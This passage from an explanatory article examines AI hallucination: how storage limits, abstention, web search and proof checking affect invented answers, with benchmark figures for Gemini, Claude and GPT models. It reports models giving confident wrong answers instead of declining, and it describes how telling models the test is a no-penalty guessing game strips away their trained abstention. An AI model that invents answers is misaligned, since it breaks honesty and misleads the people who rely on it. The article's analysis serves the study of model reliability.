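| 1 billion | 0% | 4.2 gigabytes |

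Each tenfold increase in storage covers only about 11 per cent more of the questions. Going from a hundred million facts to a billion removes all the remaining errors, because the whole list is then stored, and the answers would fit on a phone. An engineer who had only gone from one million facts to a hundred million might well conclude that the errors would never end.

If there were a trillion facts instead of a billion, storing the billion that people ask about most would leave about a quarter of questions uncovered. If the list is endless but people ask in proportion to 1/rank², the top million facts cover all but about six questions in ten million. The uncovered share then approaches zero as storage grows but never reaches it. Whether step 5 is true of facts that a system could store therefore depends on whether the list of questions has an end.

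A system can also decline a question its facts don't cover instead of giving a false answer. If a system with ten million facts declined nine in ten of these questions, it would give invented answers to only about 2 per cent of all questions. Recognising which questions to decline also takes memory, which the table leaves out.

### What each remedy changes

More memory lets a model store more rare facts, and larger models do seem to know more. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests models' knowledge with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It scores each reply as right, wrong, partly right or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. A model that answers half the questions correctly and the other half wrongly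 therefore has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, not 50 per cent.

Accuracy rose strongly with model size on the first version of the test, which had 6,000 questions, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 53 per cent right, 14 percentage points more than the previous best model. But its hallucination rate was 88 per cent, the same as that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was just as likely to guess when it lacked the correct answer.

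A model that can consult external records is not limited to what it can store. The records can be as large as the web, and the model only has to find the right page and read it. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, while a version with web search answered 90 per cent. The test favours web search because it includes only questions whose answers its makers could confirm on the web.

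Search has also improved faster than memory in at least one line of models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35 per cent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of questions that tests memory, and 55 per cent fewer on a set that tests search.

Search cannot find facts that nobody wrote down, and it introduces errors of its own. A page may be false or out of date, and a search engine may return the wrong one, sometimes because its vectors have too few dimensions. A model may also misread a good source. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, gives models the source documents and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But a model can fail the test in many other ways, so the result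 does not measure how often either model invents facts.

If answers are checked, the system producing them doesn't itself have to be reliable. In mathematics, a proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects an invalid step however fluent it is. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

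A good checker can turn a very unreliable source into a reliable one. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a hundred. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one valid proof. The checker discards the invalid ones, and if no valid proof remains, the system abstains.

A proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to make sure that this statement matches the intended theorem, and the checker itself must be free of serious bugs. Calculators and test programs can similarly check arithmetic and software, but the only way to check a birthday is to compare it with a record.

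Abstention adds no knowledge, and a change of wording can be enough to stop it, as with GPT-5-mini. The research group Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that in August 2026 the group began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Without that instruction, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82 per cent of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 per cent. With it, the average share of questions declined by the models that Epoch AI retested fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent.

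The wide spread before the change suggests that developers have trained very different habits into their models. Users can also unintentionally undo this training by how they phrase a request.

A model that answers more readily gets more questions right and more wrong, the same trade-off as between forgetting and false acceptance. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured this for two successive Anthropic models. Claude Fable 5 got 65.4 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions right, with a hallucination rate of 63.6 per cent, while Fable 5.1 got 67.2 per cent right, with a rate of 72.6 per cent. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0 to 23.8 per cent, so the newer model gave one more wrong answer for every additional right one. The *System Card* (2026) reports the same pattern in Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Mythos 5.1 abstained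 less often than Mythos 5 and had a slightly lower net score, though the difference was within the margin of error.

### Error rates of current models

AA-Omniscience's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. On version 1.1, which dates from October 2026, Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 and gets 68 per cent of the questions right. These figures determine the rest by simple algebra:

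| Percentage of all questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about a quarter of its definite answers are wrong, compared with about 7 per cent of Gemini's. Gemini is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

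Gemini 3 Pro got 53 per cent of questions right and about 40 per cent wrong on the earlier version of the test. Google's models have since cut wrong answers to about 5 per hundred questions, while right answers rose by only about 6 per hundred. The comparison is rough because the questions have changed, but most of the drop in wrong answers must have come from declining to answer, since the gain in knowledge was too small to explain it.

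Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4 per cent, so it gives a wrong answer to fewer than 4 questions in 100. But it is not among the top three on the main score, so it can't have got more than about 48 per cent right. On the older version, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters. A model that small can store far fewer facts than any of the others, so it should have had one of the highest rates if a shortage of memory forced systems to invent answers.

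The best scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than wrong. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, and only 4 of the 40 models tested were above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached 33, according to Artificial Analysis, and GPT-6 Astra reached 44 before version 1.1 replaced the questions. That version left out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 on it probably understates the progress. Memorising the published questions does not seem to explain the scores, because 86 models did almost equally well on the questions the firm keeps private.

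The newest models lead on knowledge. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on version 1.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra second. If that ranking includes older models, both score at least 68 per cent, the accuracy of Fable 5.1. An accuracy ranking doesn't show which of the two invents less. The hallucination rate can make an improved model look worse. Claude Opus 5's rate rose by 14 points to 50 per cent, as The Decoder reported, yet its overall score was 7 points higher than its predecessor's.

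Models' knowledge has also risen on SimpleQA Verified, where Google DeepMind reported accuracy of 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI now tells models to guess in its version of the test, so it measures only what they can recall, and almost every miss is a wrong answer that the instructions encouraged.

Both tests favour hard questions, so these percentages are not the error rates an ordinary user sees. SimpleQA's questions were originally chosen because GPT-4 found them difficult. OpenAI found much lower error rates on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine reports them as 1.1 per cent of claims for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025. An AI program with web access did the grading, so its own mistakes affect the figures.

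Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a long answer. In one measurement, 5.8 per cent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses contained at least one major error. If each claim has a 0.8 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a reply with seven claims has about a one in twenty chance of containing an error, and a document with a hundred claims is more likely than not to contain one.
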